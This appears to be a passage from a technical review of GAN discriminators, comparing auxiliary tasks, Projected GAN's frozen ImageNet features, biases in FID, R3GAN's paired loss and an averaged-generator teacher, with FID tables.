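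InsGen's contrastive tasks improved on ADA at every dataset size, including the full set, so an auxiliary task can add something that augmentation does not. A later contrastive method, *FakeCLR* (2022), improved on InsGen's FID by 3.19 points with 100 faces but by only 0.58 with 5,000. The gain shrinks partly because FID is lower with more data.

Overfitting also complicates the CIFAR-10 results, which make up much of the evidence for rotation prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between the discriminator's training and validation accuracy grew even with all the training images, and Karras and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a limited-data benchmark. SS-GAN's gain there may therefore come partly from less memorisation. That can't explain all of it, since CIFAR-100 has as many images and rotation prediction barely helped on it. Karras and colleagues also found that several StyleGAN2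 features that help on larger images hurt results on CIFAR-10. They call this somewhat alarming, because conclusions from CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere.

### Discriminators built on frozen features

One way to keep a discriminator from losing general features is to take them from a pretrained network and never update them. In *Image Manipulation with Perceptual Discriminators*, Sungatullina, Zakharov and colleagues (2018) did this for tasks such as adding a smile to a photographed face. They built an ImageNet classifier into the discriminator so that it would have good features throughout training. But the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero, so they had to pretrain the generator. The method therefore failed for generators that start from noise.

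*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) made the idea work for such generators. In a Projected GAN, an image passes through a small frozen classifier. Fixed random convolutions then mix the classifier's features, and four small discriminators, or heads, each judge the mixed features from a different depth of the network. Of these parts, only the heads are trained.

The frozen layers cannot forget anything, but the heads still train against a changing generator. They can forget how to use a feature, or rely on one easy cue among many. Sauer and colleagues suspected the second problem. They hypothesised that a discriminator can concentrate on part of the feature space and disregard the rest, and they added the random mixing to spread out the most prominent features. The table gives FID on church photographs as a multiple of the FID of an ordinary GAN:

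| Depths with a head | No mixing | Mixing across channels | Mixing across channels and depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shallowest | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All four | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

Without mixing, adding heads on the deeper features made the GAN worse than one with no pretrained features. With full mixing, the same four heads gave the best result in the table. These results fit the shortcut hypothesis fairly well, but mixing may also help by making the heads' task harder, which would keep them from overpowering the generator. Sauer and colleagues evaluated the generated images but did not check which features the heads used.

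Across all the networks tried in the discriminator, ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with FID. A compact EfficientNet gave an FID of 1.65 on churches, while the best classifier, a large vision transformer with 85% ImageNet accuracy, gave 12.38. This is another reason to doubt that linear probes for object classes measure how useful a discriminator is to its generator.

On images of churches, Projected GAN passed StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, while StyleGAN2 needed 88 million to reach it. *Exploiting Pre-trained Feature Networks for Generative Adversarial Networks in Audio-domain Loop Generation* (2022) also found that training was faster for short pieces of music, taking about two hours instead of ten, though the output was slightly less varied when StyleGAN2 was the generator.

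On animal photographs, with about 5,000 images of each kind, one can compare it with an auxiliary task:

| FID | Cats | Dogs | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.13 | 19.37 | 3.48 |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA | 3.55 | 7.40 | 3.05 |
| With ADA and InsGen's contrastive tasks | 2.60 | 5.44 | 1.77 |
| Projected GAN | 2.16 | 4.52 | 2.17 |

Frozen features won on two of the three sets. The comparison may flatter them, however, because FID also uses a network trained on ImageNet.

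### Why ImageNet features can flatter FID

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that FID depends heavily on ImageNet's classes, which include no category for people. On generated portraits, the score is most sensitive to areas outside the face, such as those with bow ties and seat belts. They then selected StyleGAN2 faces so that Inception-v3's top predictions were distributed as they are for real faces. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although no individual image had changed. The distance measured with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 0.7%.

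A discriminator with ImageNet features can also push a generator to improve its FID without producing better images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a FastGAN with ImageNet pretraining that matched StyleGAN2's FID but did worse when people judged the images.

A more striking comparison comes from Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*. They scored the same models with FID and with a version that uses an untrained network:

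| Model | Faces, FID | Faces, untrained network | Churches, FID | Churches, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.00 | 1.58 | 4.60 | 2.73 |
| Projected GAN | 3.90 | 79.3 | 2.11 | 5.7 |

On both datasets, Projected GAN had the better FID but the worse score from the untrained network. The untrained network's score is noisy, but the fiftyfold difference on faces is far too large to be noise. Projected GAN's faces must differ from real ones in ways that ImageNet features barely capture.

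Sauer and colleagues prove that the ideal generator matches the real distribution in the frozen feature space, but the proof doesn't cover properties that those features discard. Freezing the network prevents it from forgetting, but also from learning to detect those properties. Sauer and colleagues also report that some generated animals were well-drawn heads floating on blank backgrounds, and that some faces had wrong proportions despite an excellent FID. They point out that image classifiers lose little accuracy when the background is missing, so a discriminator built on one may not train the generator to make realistic backgrounds.

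The leak probably doesn't fully explain Projected GAN's success. In one comparison, a network trained with CLIP's method gave an FID of 3.80 on churches, slightly better than the 4.40 from the same architecture trained on ImageNet classes.

StyleGAN-XL, a larger descendant of Projected GAN, also uses an ImageNet classifier in its discriminator. It has an FID of 2.19 on faces and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, but its recall on CIFAR-10 is only 0.47. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real data a generator covers. R3GAN, which uses no pretrained features, has a slightly worse FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 but a recall of 0.57.

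### R3GAN: a different loss and a modern network

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, designed R3GAN as a simple modern baseline, and it has no auxiliary task. Its discriminator judges real and generated images in pairs. If $D$ is the logit, with higher values for real images, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\big)\big]$$

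and the generator tries to reverse the difference. An ordinary discriminator can separate the two groups with a single boundary, and the generator can then move all its images just across that boundary without covering the data. In a paired loss, the score that a generated image has to beat depends on the real image beside it. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this removes the bad local minima in which the generator omits part of the data.

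They add the R1 penalty on real images and the same penalty, R2, on generated images, and prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the solution. On Stacked MNIST, training with R1 alone diverged under both the ordinary and the paired loss. With both penalties, the generator covered 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations under the ordinary loss and all of them under the paired loss. The best version of SSGAN-MS had covered 976, though with a different network.

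Most of R3GAN's improvement in FID came from its architecture. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 on faces in a short training run. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a series of changes to the networks lowered it to 7.05. The loss therefore accounts for only about 15% of the drop from 12.46 to 7.05, although Huang and colleagues argue that its stability made the other changes possible.

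With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 3.31 for InsGen. On CIFAR-10 with class labels, it scored 1.96, compared with 2.42 for StyleGAN2-ADA. Other researchers have started to build on R3GAN. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, uses it to generate images of embryos.

Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN's discriminator for forgetting. The two penalties may prevent it, as Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments would suggest, or some forgetting may do no harm in a GAN that trains stably. Either way, a GAN can get very good scores without a self-supervised task to protect its discriminator's features.

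### An averaged generator as teacher

Many GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged generator to make the final images. Nowinowski and Krawiec also use it during training. The averaged generator and the active generator each turn the same noise vector into an image, and an extra loss, with weight $\alpha$, penalises the active generator for the perceptual difference between the two images. Nowinowski and Krawiec describe the average as a long-term memory that should help training avoid catastrophic forgetting.

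Their proof concerns a GAN whose only real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs a number $\theta$, the discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$, and $\phi$ is the running average of $\theta$. With the other constants set to 1, training in small steps follows

$$\dot\theta=-\psi-\alpha(\theta-\phi),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta,\qquad \dot\phi=\eta(\theta-\phi)$$

where $\eta$ is the speed at which the average follows the generator. Whether $\theta$ settles at 0 depends on the roots of

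$$\lambda^3+(\alpha+\eta)\lambda^2+\lambda+\eta=0$$

Without the extra loss, $\alpha=0$ and the left side factors into $(\lambda+\eta)(\lambda^2+1)$. Two roots are then $\pm i$, so the generator and discriminator circle the solution forever. For any positive $\alpha$, all three roots have negative real parts, so they spiral into the solution. The proof covers only this one-parameter generator and a simplified loss.

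Experiments on real images mostly agree with it:

| FID | Baseline | With averaged teacher | Originally published baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA, faces | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.30 |
| Projected GAN, faces | 3.90 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| StyleNAT, faces | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.05 |
| Projected GAN, churches | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.59 |

The method improves Projected GAN's score on faces by 19% over the rerun baseline but only 7% over the published score, which the rerun did not reproduce. A second run with the same settings gave 3.21, so the improvement is probably real. On churches, the published baseline is still better than the improved model. The method also lengthened training by 51% to 59% for the first two GANs on a single graphics card.

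The gain did not require pretrained features. With StyleGAN2-ADA, comparing the two images using the discriminator's early layers gave 3.52, and comparing them pixel by pixel gave 3.46. Pulling the generator's weights directly towards older ones helped much less, with a best score of 3.85 for Projected GAN on faces.

This evidence about the discriminator is indirect because the new loss trains only the generator. The loss does make the discriminator's task change more slowly. For StyleGAN2-ADA on faces, the average perceptual distance between images made from the same noise at different checkpoints fell from 0.375 to 0.295. If a changing task causes forgetting, a steadier generator should reduce it, but Nowinowski and Krawiec did not probe the discriminator for forgetting.

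### Transformer GANs and diffusion models

The averaged teacher helped every GAN in these experiments except StyleNAT, which has a transformer generator. With the teacher, StyleNAT's FID was better than the baseline's until the learning rate began to fall near the end of training, when the baseline overtook it.

The transformer GAN of Hyun, Lee and Heo still has something close to an auxiliary task, which is to match DINOv2's features. The targets come from that large pretrained network instead of from a puzzle such as predicting rotation. The GAN's discriminator can also keep adapting its features, unlike Projected GAN's frozen layers.

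GANs are now often used to speed up diffusion models, which need much more computation to generate an image. Nowinowski and Krawiec describe distilling a diffusion model into a GAN for this purpose as common. Pretrained features seem to matter in related work too, since only the discriminators built on frozen pretrained networks helped Lin, Zhang and colleagues' diffusion model. Like Projected GAN's discriminators, these get general features from earlier training, without a second task.

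### ImageNet scores since SS-GAN

The large version of SS-GAN had an FID of 23.6 on ImageNet, and R3GAN has scores of 1 to 2. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ in image size and in their use of labels:

| Model | Width in pixels | Class labels | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-GAN, large version | 128 | No | 23.6 |
| BigGAN, Lucic and colleagues | 128 | Yes | 8.4 |
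| BigGAN with DiffAugment | 128 | Yes | 6.80 |
| BigGAN-deep | 64 | Yes | 4.06 |
| R3GAN | 64 | Yes | 2.09 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 64 | Yes | 1.52 |
| SS-GAN, Lee and Town | 32 | No | 21.79 |
| R3GAN | 32 | Yes | 1.27 |

The DiffAugment score also uses ImageNet's validation images as the reference set, and StyleGAN-XL's score benefits from the model's ImageNet features. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested R3GAN on ImageNet images wider than 64 pixels.

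The drop from 23.6 to 2.09 is roughly elevenfold. Going from SS-GAN to a BigGAN with labels accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and going from there to BigGAN-deep on 64-pixel images accounts for another 2.1. Only the remaining factor of 1.9, between BigGAN-deep and R3GAN, comes from comparing models with the same image size and use of labels.
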